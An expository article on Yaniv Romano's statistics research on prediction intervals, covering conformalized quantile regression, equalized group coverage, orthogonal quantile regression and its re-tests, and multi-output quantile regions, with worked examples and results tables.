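# Yaniv Romano's research on improving the conditional coverage of prediction intervals

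## Before 2021: coverage on average and coverage for each input

A prediction interval is a range of values that a statistical model gives instead of a single guess. For example, a model of how far a drug lowers blood pressure might predict a drop of 10 to 15 mmHg for a patient instead of 12. An interval covers the true outcome if it contains it, and intervals should do this at a target rate, often 90%. The rate can refer to the average over all patients or to each kind of patient separately. Existing methods can guarantee average coverage with almost no assumptions about the data. Coverage for each kind of patient is much harder to guarantee, and intervals that reach the target rate on average can miss the true outcome far more often for some patients than for others.

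Yaniv Romano, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and of computer science at the Technion in Israel, has worked on this gap with several groups of co-authors. Romano (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, describes the broader aim as studying when and how statistical inference and machine learning can strengthen each other. One early result, conformalized quantile regression (CQR), came from a postdoc at Stanford. The Washington Post used it to estimate the outstanding votes in the 2020 US presidential election.

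### Marginal and conditional coverage

Write $X$ for the input (age, symptoms, family history), $Y$ for the outcome and $C(X)$ for the interval. The user picks a miscoverage level $\alpha$, the share of cases the interval may miss, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ means a 90% target. An algorithm receives $n$ past cases and then the input of a new one, numbered $n+1$. Marginal coverage is the requirement

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

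where the probability runs over the past cases, the new input and the new outcome together. Conditional coverage holds the new input fixed:

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients belong to one group and 20% to another. The intervals cover 95% of outcomes in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. Average coverage is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$, which meets the 90% target. But out of 1,000 patients, the intervals miss the outcome for 40 of the 800 in the larger group and 60 of the 200 in the smaller, so a patient in the smaller group is six times as likely to receive a wrong interval.

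Marginal coverage alone allows far more lopsided cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. This is possible if patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total. Researchers later studied how much an average guarantee implies about individual inputs.

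### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

One way to get intervals that adapt to the input is to predict quantiles. The 5% quantile for input $x$ is the value below which 5% of the outcomes at $x$ fall. For every $x$, the interval from the true 5% quantile to the true 95% quantile contains 90% of the outcomes. Intervals built from the true quantiles therefore have conditional coverage, and they are longer where outcomes vary more.

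Quantile regression tries to estimate these curves from data. Ordinary regression finds a conditional mean by minimizing squared errors; quantile regression minimizes the pinball loss, which charges different prices for errors in the two directions. For quantile level $\tau$, outcome $y$ and prediction $\hat y$ it is

$$\rho_\tau(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y > \hat y, \\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat y - y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

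At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is 9 for an outcome 10 units above the prediction and 1 for an outcome 10 units below it. Suppose a single prediction is used for ten past outcomes, the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Predicting the median, 5.5, gives a total loss of 12.5. Predicting 8 gives 5.5, and any value from 9 to 10 gives the minimum, 4.5. Raising the prediction by a small step reduces the total by 0.9 of the step for each outcome above it and increases the total by 0.1 of the step for each outcome below, so the total stops falling once nine outcomes lie below the prediction for each one above. Quantile regression minimizes the same loss, but with a function of $x$, such as a neural network, in place of a single number.

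The estimated curves have no such guarantee. If the input is continuous, the training data will rarely contain two cases with the same $x$, so the model has to estimate the quantiles at one point from outcomes at others, and a flexible network can overfit. For some models, the estimates provably converge to the true quantiles as the sample grows, under regularity conditions, but this doesn't guarantee that they are accurate for a given sample. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, fitted 5% and 95% quantiles on eleven benchmark data sets. Their neural networks covered 88.51% of test outcomes on average and their random forests 92.62%, against a target of 90%. These errors are mild, but they also cite experiments by other researchers in which the coverage of networks with a 95% target fell well below 50% under some training settings.

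### Split conformal prediction and CQR

Conformal prediction, a framework due largely to the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, repairs the average. Its cheapest version, split conformal prediction, divides the data into a training set and a calibration set. The user fits any model $\hat\mu$ of the mean outcome on the training set, then records the absolute error $|Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)|$ for each of the $m$ calibration cases. The method sorts these errors and takes the one with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus that error. (With fewer than nine calibration cases the rank exceeds $m$ and the interval is the whole number line.)

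These intervals have the guaranteed average coverage, but they all have the same length, so they are too long where outcomes are easy to predict and too short where they are hard to predict. CQR keeps the calibration step but estimates quantiles instead of the mean.

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit a lower quantile $\hat q_{lo}(x)$ and an upper quantile $\hat q_{hi}(x)$, for example the 5% and 95% quantiles.
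3. For each calibration case compute the score $E_i = \max\{\hat q_{lo}(X_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - \hat q_{hi}(X_i)\}$.
4. Let $Q$ be the score with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$, and return $C(x) = [\hat q_{lo}(x) - Q,\; \hat q_{hi}(x) + Q]$ for a new input.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, counted as positive outside the interval and negative inside. If the fitted interval is 10 to 20, an outcome of 23 scores 3 and an outcome of 12 scores $-2$. Because scores can be negative, $Q$ can be negative too, which lets CQR shorten the intervals when the fitted ones are too wide overall.

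The guarantee assumes exchangeability, the condition that the cases would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. The quantile model never saw the calibration cases or the new case, so their scores are exchangeable too. With 99 calibration cases, the new score is therefore equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The new outcome lies inside the interval exactly when its score is no larger than $Q$, the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens with probability at least 90/100. This holds even if the fitted quantiles are inaccurate. If no two scores tie, coverage also cannot exceed $1-\alpha + 1/(m+1)$, so the intervals are not needlessly cautious on average.

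In the eleven-data-set comparison, Romano and colleagues measured 90.05% coverage for CQR with neural networks, at an average interval length of 1.40 after rescaling the outcomes. Split conformal prediction with a network for the mean had an average length of 2.16 at about the same coverage. An older variant, which scales the errors by an estimate of their local size, averaged 1.81. CQR's intervals were also a little shorter than those of the uncalibrated quantile networks (1.49), although those networks were trained on the whole training set. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that CQR typically gave tighter intervals than another method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression.

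Exchangeability failed in CQR's first real-world use, the Washington Post's election-night model. According to Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021), the first counts tend to come from small communities with more in-person voting, and they rarely resemble the final result. The Post's modellers, Lenny Bronner and John Cherian, had to add the assumption that a shift in votes since 2016 in a county that had finished counting would recur in similar counties. They checked the model against every presidential election from 1992 on and found that its predictions closely matched the outcomes, which is reassuring but is empirical evidence rather than a mathematical guarantee like the theorem.

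### One correction for all inputs

CQR's intervals vary with $x$, but it widens or narrows all of them using the same $Q$, which is chosen to correct average coverage.

An invented example shows how little CQR's correction can do for uneven coverage. Outcomes are spread evenly between $-10$ and 10 in the larger group of patients (80%), and between $-20$ and 20 in the smaller group (20%). The intervals that cover 90% of each group are $[-9, 9]$ and $[-18, 18]$. The fitted model returns the correct interval for the larger group but $[-10, 10]$ for the smaller group, which covers only half of that group. Average coverage is 82%. With a large calibration set, CQR adds about 0.89 to each end of every interval to bring the average to 90%. Coverage in the larger group, already correct, rises to 98.9%. In the smaller group, which needed a correction of 8, coverage rises only from 50% to 54.4%.

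Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2024) found the same pattern in a simulation in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*. They placed few training points near $x = 0$, where the outcome's mean also oscillates fast, and trained a network on 100 cases in each of 150 repetitions. CQR severely undercovered near zero and overcovered elsewhere. Multiplying the correction by the length of the fitted interval, a variant that Sesia and Candès had tried, did not help. Interval length reflects how much outcomes vary, but the correction has to make up for errors in the estimated quantiles, which need not be largest where outcomes vary most. When Rossellini and colleagues instead scaled the correction by the disagreement among several fitted versions of the quantile model, coverage stayed close to 90% across the range. However, they had chosen training settings that encouraged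 overfitting. They note that on real data, quantile models often come close to 90% before any calibration, which leaves only a small correction to distribute. Most of the unevenness then comes from the fitted quantiles themselves, which Feldman, Bates and Romano had tried to improve in 2021 with a training penalty.

### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no calibration step can guarantee 90% coverage at every input, under assumptions as weak as CQR's, and still give useful intervals. In Barber and colleagues' version of the theorem, any method with conditional coverage for all possible distributions must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input value that has zero probability. Every individual value of a continuous input, such as exact weight or blood pressure, has zero probability.

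Intuitively, a finite sample cannot rule out a surprise at a single point. Suppose a method has 1,000 past cases and an input $x$. Suppose the population is then changed in a tiny neighbourhood of $x$, containing a millionth of all cases, so that every outcome there is some remote value such as 5,000,000. The chance that any of the 1,000 past cases falls in the neighbourhood is below 0.1%, so the method almost always receives the same data and returns the same interval as before. In the changed population, the guarantee requires the interval at $x$ to contain 5,000,000 about 90% of the time, so it must do so in the original population too. The same argument applies to every number, so only an interval of infinite expected length can satisfy the guarantee. One method that does satisfy it returns the whole number line with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, which conveys nothing about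 the outcome.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker requirement would avoid the problem. They required coverage only within groups that make up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, but within every such group. One way to meet this requirement is to raise the marginal target until coverage holds even if all the misses fall in one group. With a 95% target and groups of at least 10%, the marginal miss rate has to be $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, so the user needs 99.5% intervals. Their main theorem shows that, for continuous inputs, no method does essentially better in expected length. The intervals can be shorter if the user restricts the groups, for instance to a fixed partition by age and sex, or to sets whose shape is simple enough relative to the sample size.

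*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from the same impossibility result for continuous inputs. But the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, including those with a spike at a single point. If the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with $x$, a method can approach conditional coverage as data accumulate, and CQR attains it in the limit if its quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles. After 2019, researchers could therefore secure an exact guarantee for a few groups or try to improve conditional coverage in practice without one, and Romano worked on both.

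### Equalized coverage for groups named in advance

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *With Malice Towards None*, took up the case in which the user can list the groups that matter, such as racial groups in a medical or judicial setting. Their requirement, equalized coverage, is

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}, A_{n+1}) \mid A_{n+1} = a\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

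where $A$ records the group. The method is CQR with one change: the calibration scores of each group yield a separate correction for that group. The ranking argument then applies inside each group and gives a finite-sample guarantee there. All groups can still share one quantile model, so a small group benefits from the data of the others.

The test used a US survey of medical expenditure with 15,656 people, 139 input features and a score for each person's use of health services, which the researchers put on a logarithmic scale. They compared white and non-white respondents over 40 random splits of the data. The target coverage was 90%, and all versions used neural networks. The table gives coverage, with average interval length in brackets, for the versions in which both groups share a model.

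| Method | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, one correction | 92.0% (2.91) | 87.1% (2.91) |
| Split conformal, correction per group | 90.4% (2.74) | 90.2% (3.15) |
| CQR, one correction | 90.5% (2.53) | 89.4% (3.08) |
| CQR, correction per group | 90.2% (2.53) | 90.1% (3.10) |

Separate corrections closed a coverage gap of almost five percentage points for split conformal prediction. The gap was already small for CQR because its quantile model had widened the intervals for white respondents, whose use of services was harder to predict. On these data, the separate correction mainly added a guarantee to CQR's already good result.

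The intervals still differ in length between the groups, and the paper argues against forcing them to match, because a longer interval indicates that the model's predictions are more uncertain for that group. More data or better features may reduce that uncertainty. A more serious limit is that the method needs a record of each person's group, which the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use. The guarantee also does not extend to subgroups within a group. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* that equal coverage for women and men does not show how well the intervals cover low-income women. One can add finer groups, but each then has fewer calibration cases, which makes its correction less stable.

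### Conditional histograms

The other response is to estimate the outcome's whole distribution at each input, without a list of groups. *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms* (Sesia and Romano, 2021) divides the range of outcomes into bins and uses a model, typically one that predicts many quantiles at once, to estimate the probability of each bin given $x$. The interval is the shortest run of adjacent bins whose probabilities add up to at least a level $\tau$, which is set by calibration. The score of a calibration case is, roughly, the smallest $\tau$ at which its interval contains the true outcome. If the histograms are inaccurate, the procedure may need a $\tau$ of, for example, 0.94 to cover 90% of outcomes. Raising $\tau$ lengthens the interval more where the histogram is more spread out, so the adjustment, unlike CQR's, changes the interval's length by an amount that depends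 on the input.

Most of the gain came from shorter intervals. CQR usually leaves 5% of the probability on each side of a 90% interval, which makes the interval longer than necessary when outcomes are skewed. In a simulated example with strong skew, the histogram method's intervals ran from the bottom of the distribution to its 90% quantile and had an average length of 3.2, compared with 5.2 for CQR. Both methods had an estimated conditional coverage of 90%. On the real data sets, the histogram intervals were again the shortest, and all the methods did well on the study's measure of conditional coverage, which was the lowest coverage rate in any well-populated slice of the input space.

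Marginal coverage holds in finite samples here too, by the usual ranking argument. The theorem on conditional coverage is asymptotic, and its assumptions include independent cases, an outcome distribution with a single peak, and a model that converges to the true distribution of $Y$ given $X$. Sesia and Romano call the last assumption crucial and concede that it may be hard to validate in practice. In a finite sample, $\tau$ is still one number for all inputs, so if the histograms are badly wrong in one region, the intervals can undercover there and still reach 90% coverage on average by overcovering elsewhere.

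## 2021: penalizing dependence between interval length and coverage

Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021) introduced orthogonal quantile regression (OQR) in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*. OQR changes how a model is trained, whereas CQR and the histogram method correct a model after training. The method adds a term to the training loss that grows when an interval's length helps predict whether the interval covers the outcome.

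In the clinic example, coverage was 95% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. Suppose the intervals are 10 mmHg long in the larger group and 20 mmHg long in the smaller. A doctor who sees a 20 mmHg interval knows it is more likely to be wrong than a 10 mmHg one. If coverage were 90% in both groups, the length would not indicate how likely an interval is to be wrong.

### Why length and coverage are independent when every input has the right coverage

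The coverage indicator $V$ is 1 when the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Proposition 1 of the paper states that if coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every input, then $V$ is independent of the interval's length $L$.

1. Once the model is trained, the input determines the length. Pick any length $l$ and collect all the inputs whose intervals have that length.
2. Coverage is $1-\alpha$ at each of these inputs, so it is also $1-\alpha$ on average over the collection: $\mathbb{P}(V=1 \mid L=l) = 1-\alpha$.
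3. The same averaging over all inputs gives $\mathbb{P}(V=1) = 1-\alpha$.
4. Learning the length therefore never changes the probability of coverage. Since $V$ has only two values, this is what independence means.

The first step fails for intervals chosen partly at random. The method from the impossibility results that randomly returns either the entire number line or the empty set has 90% coverage at every input, yet the interval's length determines whether it covers the true value. In the final version of the paper, Feldman and colleagues therefore restrict the proposition to a "fixed, deterministic" interval function.

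If outcomes are continuous, intervals between the true quantiles meet the proposition's condition, so their length and coverage are independent. If a fitted model's interval length and coverage are dependent, its coverage must be wrong for some inputs. Coverage can also be wrong for some inputs when the two are independent, which matters for later tests of the measures built on this idea.

### The training objective

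OQR chooses the lower and upper quantile functions that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(Y_i, f_{lo}(X_i), f_{hi}(X_i)\big) + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(L,V).$$

Here $\ell$ is the sum of the pinball losses for the two quantiles, $\mathcal{R}$ measures the dependence between length and coverage, and $\gamma$ sets how much the dependence counts. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary quantile regression. The simpler of the two penalties is the absolute value of Pearson's correlation,

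$$\mathcal{R}_{corr}(L,V) = \left|\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,V)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(L)}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)}}\right|.$$

In the clinic example, the covariance is $-0.4$ and the standard deviations are 4 and 0.3, so the penalty is about 0.33. It would be zero if both groups had 90% coverage.

Correlation registers only linear dependence. Suppose intervals of length 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and cover 85%, 100% and 85% of outcomes. The correlation is zero, although length clearly matters. The second penalty, the square root of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), can detect such patterns. HSIC uses kernels, functions that score how similar two values are. With a kernel $k$ for lengths, a kernel $m$ for coverage indicators, and three cases drawn independently, it is

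$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[k(L,L')\,m(V,V')] + \mathbb{E}[k(L,L')]\,\mathbb{E}[m(V,V')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(L,L')\,m(V,V'')].$$

Roughly, it measures whether cases with similar interval lengths also tend to have the same coverage result. With suitable kernels, it is zero only when length and coverage are independent.

Neither penalty works directly with gradient descent, because the coverage indicator jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. During training, OQR replaces it with a smooth stand-in:

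$$\hat V_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 + \tanh\big(c\,\min\{Y_i - \hat q_{lo}(X_i),\; \hat q_{hi}(X_i) - Y_i\}\big)\Big], \qquad c = 5000.$$

The minimum is CQR's score with the sign reversed, so it is positive inside the interval and negative outside. The stand-in equals 0.5 at either end of the interval and rises so steeply that, on outcomes rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, it reaches 0.99995 just 0.001 inside the interval. A small training step can therefore change the penalty only through the interval's length, except for the few outcomes that lie almost exactly on an end.

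The penalty also needs large batches because each training step computes it from a single batch. At 90% coverage, a batch of 32 cases contains about three misses, too few to tell whether misses occur more often with long or short intervals. Feldman and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which contain about 100 misses, and they list the need for large batches as a technical limitation.

They also tried the penalty with another quantile loss, the interval score, which adds the interval's length to $2/\alpha$ times the outcome's distance outside it. As Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues point out in *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024), this score is proportional to the summed pinball losses for a fixed $\alpha$. The practical difference was that the networks trained with the interval score learned all quantile levels at once instead of two.

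### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 assumes infinite data, continuous outcomes and a class of models that contains the true quantile functions. Under these conditions, the true quantiles minimize the OQR objective for every $\gamma$, because they minimize the quantile loss and their penalty is zero, the lowest possible value. If they are the only minimizer of the quantile loss, they are also the only minimizer of the objective, because any other functions have a higher loss and can't have a lower penalty.

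With infinite data and a model that can represent the true quantiles, the penalty does no harm, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a benefit either, since ordinary quantile regression has the same solution. With finite data, or a model too simple to represent the true quantiles, the two terms can conflict. The argument for using OQR in practice is heuristic and has to be tested by experiment. An overfitted network will often violate independence, and penalizing this may steer training towards better quantiles.

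### A simulation with two groups

In the first experiment, each case had 50 features. One recorded whether the case belonged to the majority (80%) or the minority (20%), and the others were random numbers between 0 and 5. Majority outcomes varied slightly around zero. Minority outcomes had additional noise, with a standard deviation of 3 in one version and 10 in another. Feldman and colleagues generated 7,000 cases and split them at random 30 times, each time using 5,040 to train a neural network, 560 to decide when to stop training and 1,400 to test it. The target coverage was 90%, and OQR used the correlation penalty. The gap and the average in the table were calculated from the published coverage rates and the 80/20 split.

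| Minority noise | Method | Majority coverage | Minority coverage | Gap (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Quantile regression | 79.6% | 66.3% | 13.3 | 77.0% |
| Low | OQR | 87.2% | 82.6% | 4.7 | 86.3% |
| High | Quantile regression | 81.1% | 68.7% | 12.3 | 78.6% |
| High | OQR | 87.0% | 83.7% | 3.2 | 86.3% |

At low noise, coverage rose by 16.2 points for the minority and 9.3 points on average, so more than half of the minority's gain was a general improvement. The other 6.9 points came from the narrower gap between the groups. CQR could have raised the average as much without the penalty, but its uniform correction would have helped mostly the majority.

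The interval lengths help explain what went wrong in the baseline. At low noise, a correct 90% interval for the minority is about 10 units long. The baseline's intervals averaged 6.45, which was too short, while OQR's averaged 9.18. In the majority, a correct interval averages about 1.5 units, and the baseline averaged 1.59 and OQR 1.62. The baseline intervals were long enough there but badly placed, because the network had fitted noise in the training data. With OQR, the network could train for more epochs (passes through the data) before overfitting, and majority coverage rose by 7.6 points with almost no increase in length.

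Even with the penalty, coverage stayed below 90% in both groups. Feldman and colleagues did not report a conformalized version of this simulation, so it is unclear how large the gap would be at equal average coverage. The baseline's failure is itself a finding, and *Colorful Pinball* (2025) cites their paper on the inherent limitations of the pinball loss for conditional coverage.

### Measuring conditional coverage without known groups

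Real data rarely come with a list of the groups on which a model performs badly, so Feldman and colleagues proposed evaluating models by the correlation and HSIC between interval length and coverage on test data. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before. Judging OQR by the correlation it minimizes during training is somewhat circular. A lower correlation on test data shows that the penalty's effect carries over to new cases, but other measures are needed to determine whether coverage became more even.

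One of these is worst-slab coverage, which Sesia and Romano had already used for the histogram method. A slab is the part of the input space between two parallel planes. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a computation that samples many directions, finds the slab with the lowest coverage along each direction among those containing at least a share $\delta$ of the data, and takes the minimum over directions. Using the same cases to find the slab and measure its coverage biases the result, so a second version measures coverage on held-out cases.

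A model could raise its worst-slab coverage by lengthening every interval. Feldman and colleagues therefore used the absolute difference between worst-slab and average coverage, which they call ΔWSC. Uniformly lengthening the intervals can still change this difference, although they write that it does not. For example, intervals long enough to cover every outcome have a ΔWSC of zero. Comparisons of ΔWSC are therefore safest between methods with the same average coverage.

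ΔWSC can also miss a large failure. In the low-noise simulation, the baseline's minority coverage was 10.6 points below average, but its ΔWSC was only 2.2 points. With OQR, the minority's shortfall fell to 3.8 points, yet ΔWSC rose slightly to 2.5. A slab perpendicular to the group feature would have isolated the minority exactly, but a random direction in 50 dimensions is unlikely to align closely with that feature.

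Two further measures compare OQR with a baseline. ΔILS is the absolute difference between average coverage and coverage on the 10% of test cases whose intervals OQR lengthened most, computed once for each method. It tests whether OQR added length where the baseline's intervals were too short. It does not detect failures among cases whose intervals OQR shortened or left unchanged. To find a group of lengthened cases that the features can describe, ΔNode uses a decision tree that predicts which cases belong to that 10%, with at most three successive splits. It then compares average coverage with coverage in the branch where these cases are most concentrated, provided the branch holds at least 5% of the sample.

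### Nine real data sets

The nine real data sets contained between 8,192 and 81,311 cases each. They concerned comments on Facebook posts, responses to blog posts, protein structure (bio), a robot arm (kin8nm), ship propulsion (naval) and three panels of the US medical expenditure survey used in the equalized-coverage study. Without calibration, ordinary quantile regression covered between 82% and 90% of outcomes, and OQR covered more on eight of the nine data sets. The more informative comparison applies CQR's calibration step to both methods, which brings the average coverage of each to about 90%. The table gives averages over 30 random splits, with CQR's value first and conformalized OQR's second.

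| Data set | Correlation | ΔWSC (points) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook 1 | 0.039 → 0.016 | 5.2 → 3.4 | 1.09 → 1.43 |
| Facebook 2 | 0.068 → 0.016 | 5.2 → 3.6 | 1.07 → 1.39 |
| Blog | 0.018 → 0.016 | 9.7 → 7.3 | 1.41 → 1.64 |
| Bio | 0.080 → 0.039 | 1.2 → 1.6 | 1.93 → 2.05 |
| Kin8nm | 0.231 → 0.189 | 1.7 → 2.9 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Naval | 0.270 → 0.061 | 2.3 → 4.1 | 0.55 → 1.51 |
| Medical 19 | 0.122 → 0.060 | 11.9 → 4.9 | 0.92 → 1.05 |
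| Medical 20 | 0.104 → 0.059 | 9.6 → 5.1 | 0.95 → 1.09 |
| Medical 21 | 0.118 → 0.069 | 10.3 → 6.9 | 0.94 → 1.05 |

Correlation fell on all nine data sets, though the change on the blog data is well within the standard error. HSIC fell on eight and rose on the blog data. ΔWSC improved on six and worsened on bio, kin8nm and naval. The change on bio could be noise (about 1.5 standard errors), but noise is a less likely explanation for the other two. Feldman and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across the measures. That is too strong for ΔWSC, which worsened on bio and naval even in their uncalibrated results.

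The six improvements are on the data sets where CQR's coverage on the worst slab was at least five points below its average coverage. On the other three, the gap was within about two points, so there was little to improve. The choice of $\gamma$ fits this pattern. Feldman and colleagues chose it for each data set from two values, and they chose the larger one on exactly the six data sets that improved. Neither value was zero, which would have left CQR unchanged. The six data sets come from only three sources (Facebook, blogs and the medical survey), so the improvements are not six independent successes.

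OQR lengthened the intervals on all nine data sets, by 6% to 31% on eight of them and by 175% on naval, with no gain in average coverage. Some of the added length was useful. On the first medical panel, coverage among the cases whose intervals OQR lengthened most differed from the average by 14.8 points under CQR and by 2.4 under OQR. ΔILS improved on all nine data sets, but ΔNode worsened on the same three as ΔWSC, though only slightly on kin8nm. The clearest cautionary case is naval, where the penalty removed most of the correlation but nearly tripled the average length, and worst-slab coverage moved further from the average.

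The trade-off also appears in *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes* (2022), where a method that produced shorter intervals than CQR had higher correlation and HSIC between interval length and coverage.

The HSIC penalty should in theory be stronger, but the correlation penalty did better in practice. In the uncalibrated experiments, the correlation penalty gave a lower correlation on all nine data sets and, to the researchers' surprise, a lower HSIC on six. They suggest that it was easier to tune because it needed less computation, which also allowed twice as many cases in each training step. The HSIC penalty usually gave slightly shorter intervals.

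### Re-tests by other groups

In *Adjusting Regression Models for Conditional Uncertainty Calibration*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared OQR with their own method on six data sets, three of them medical survey panels. Conformalized OQR had lower worst-slab coverage than conformal prediction with ordinary quantile regression on four data sets and higher on two, at almost the same average coverage. On the medical panels, where the original gains were largest, worst-slab coverage was 68%, 82% and 77% with ordinary quantile regression and 69%, 78% and 76% with OQR. These results suggest that OQR's gains depend on the training set-up, but with only five runs per data set and standard errors of up to three points, they do not show that OQR does harm.

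Gao and colleagues also simulated a case that breaks an assumption of Theorem 1. The average outcome was 2 for most inputs but 0 in a narrow band containing 5% of them, and the models were straight lines, which cannot fit this dip. By their measure, conditional coverage was 53% with the penalty (conformalized OQR) and 69% without it.

Pouplin and colleagues kept the correlation penalty but replaced the pinball loss with one that does not fix in advance which two quantiles form the interval. On eight of nine data sets, the correlation between length and coverage was 25% to 89% lower than with OQR. On kin8nm, OQR's narrow intervals still covered too few outcomes and its wide ones too many. This fits the original results, in which kin8nm had the highest correlation of the nine data sets after the penalty was added. Evidently, the penalty does not guarantee that training removes the dependence,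 and how much remains depends heavily on the loss used with it.

### The researchers' own caveats

Feldman and colleagues tested OQR only on independent draws from one population and left data that change over time to future work. They also suggested that the penalty could replace interval length with another function of the input that captures more of the unevenness in coverage, since coverage with the true quantiles is independent of every function of the input. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) includes a related approach that aims to make misses uncorrelated with the input features.

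OQR does not guarantee coverage across all inputs from a finite sample, and calibration restores only average coverage. Where intervals must be reliable for a protected group, such as one defined by race or gender, Romano and his coauthors advise combining OQR with equalized coverage, which guarantees coverage for specified groups.

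## 2021 to 2023: prediction regions for several outcomes at once

*Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) introduced a method that predicts several outcomes together. It returns a region, a set of combinations of outcomes that should contain the true combination at the target rate. Feldman, Bates and Romano gave the example of a doctor choosing a drug, who wants to know both its likely benefit and its likely side effects. The two can be related, because some drugs have worse side effects in the patients they help most. The final version appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2023.

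### Why separate intervals waste space

The simplest approach is to predict one interval for each outcome. With two outcomes and a 90% target, each interval has to contain its outcome 95% of the time. Each then misses 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is no more than 10%. The combinations of outcomes that both intervals allow form a rectangle.

The rectangle does not reflect any relation between the outcomes. Suppose the benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the side effect is spread evenly between one unit below the benefit and one unit above it. The 95% intervals run from 0.25 to 9.75 for the benefit and from 0 to 10 for the side effect, so the rectangle has an area of 95. All the possible outcomes lie in a diagonal strip with an area of 20. Most of the rectangle is therefore made up of combinations that never occur, such as a benefit of 9 with a side effect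 of 1.

### Directional quantile regression

Directional quantile regression (DQR), which statisticians had developed for linear models, removes such corners by bounding the outcomes in every direction, including diagonal ones.

1. Choose a direction, a vector $u$ of length 1, and project each outcome vector $Y$ onto it. The result is the single number $u^T Y$. One diagonal direction, for example, gives 0.71 times the benefit minus the side effect.
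2. Use the pinball loss to estimate the $\alpha$ quantile of this number for input $x$. Call the estimate $f(x,u)$.
3. Keep the half-space $\{y : u^T y \ge f(x,u)\}$, which is everything on one side of a line (or of a plane, with three outcomes). If the estimate is right, it contains a share $1-\alpha$ of the outcomes.
4. Repeat for all directions. The region is the part that all the half-spaces share.

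Feldman and colleagues replaced the linear model with a neural network that takes both $x$ and $u$ as inputs, so one network works for every direction.

A region built from 90% half-spaces covers less than 90% of outcomes, because each half-space leaves out a different 10%. The shortfall has an exact formula if the outcome vector is standard normal, with $r$ independent components of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This distribution looks the same from every direction. Each projection is also standard normal, with a 10% quantile of $-1.28$, so every boundary lies 1.28 from the origin and the shared part is a ball of radius 1.28. The squared distance from the origin follows a chi-squared distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, so the coverage is

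$$F_{\chi^2_r}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)^2\big),$$

where $F_{\chi^2_r}$ is the cumulative distribution function of that chi-squared distribution and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$ quantile of a standard normal variable. In two dimensions this equals $1 - e^{-1.64/2}$, or 56%. The table applies the formula to one to four outcomes.

| Outcomes | Coverage with 90% half-spaces | Half-space level needed for 90% coverage |
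|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 98.41% |
| 3 | 35% | 99.38% |
| 4 | 20% | 99.74% |

Raising the level of the half-spaces is a poor fix because, at 99.38%, only about six of 1,000 training cases lie beyond each boundary, too few to estimate the boundary reliably.

DQR is also limited to convex regions, whatever level is chosen, because it forms them by intersecting half-spaces. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If side effects are severe when the benefit is very small or very large and mild in between, the outcomes form a V, and a convex region that covers them must also include the space between the V's arms.

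### Reshaping the outcomes first

Feldman and colleagues' solution, spherically transformed DQR (ST-DQR), applies DQR in a space where a convex region is appropriate. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. For each input $x$, the encoder turns an outcome $y$ into a code $z$ with $r$ components, and the decoder turns the code back into an outcome. The training loss has one term for errors in the reconstructed outcomes and another that pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution.

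1. Train the autoencoder on the training set.
2. Encode the training outcomes and fit DQR to the codes.
3. For a new input, build the convex DQR region in the space of codes.
4. Decode the region. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the result can be V-shaped or curved.

In practice, the decoder maps a grid of points, so its output is a set of points that must still be turned into a solid region.

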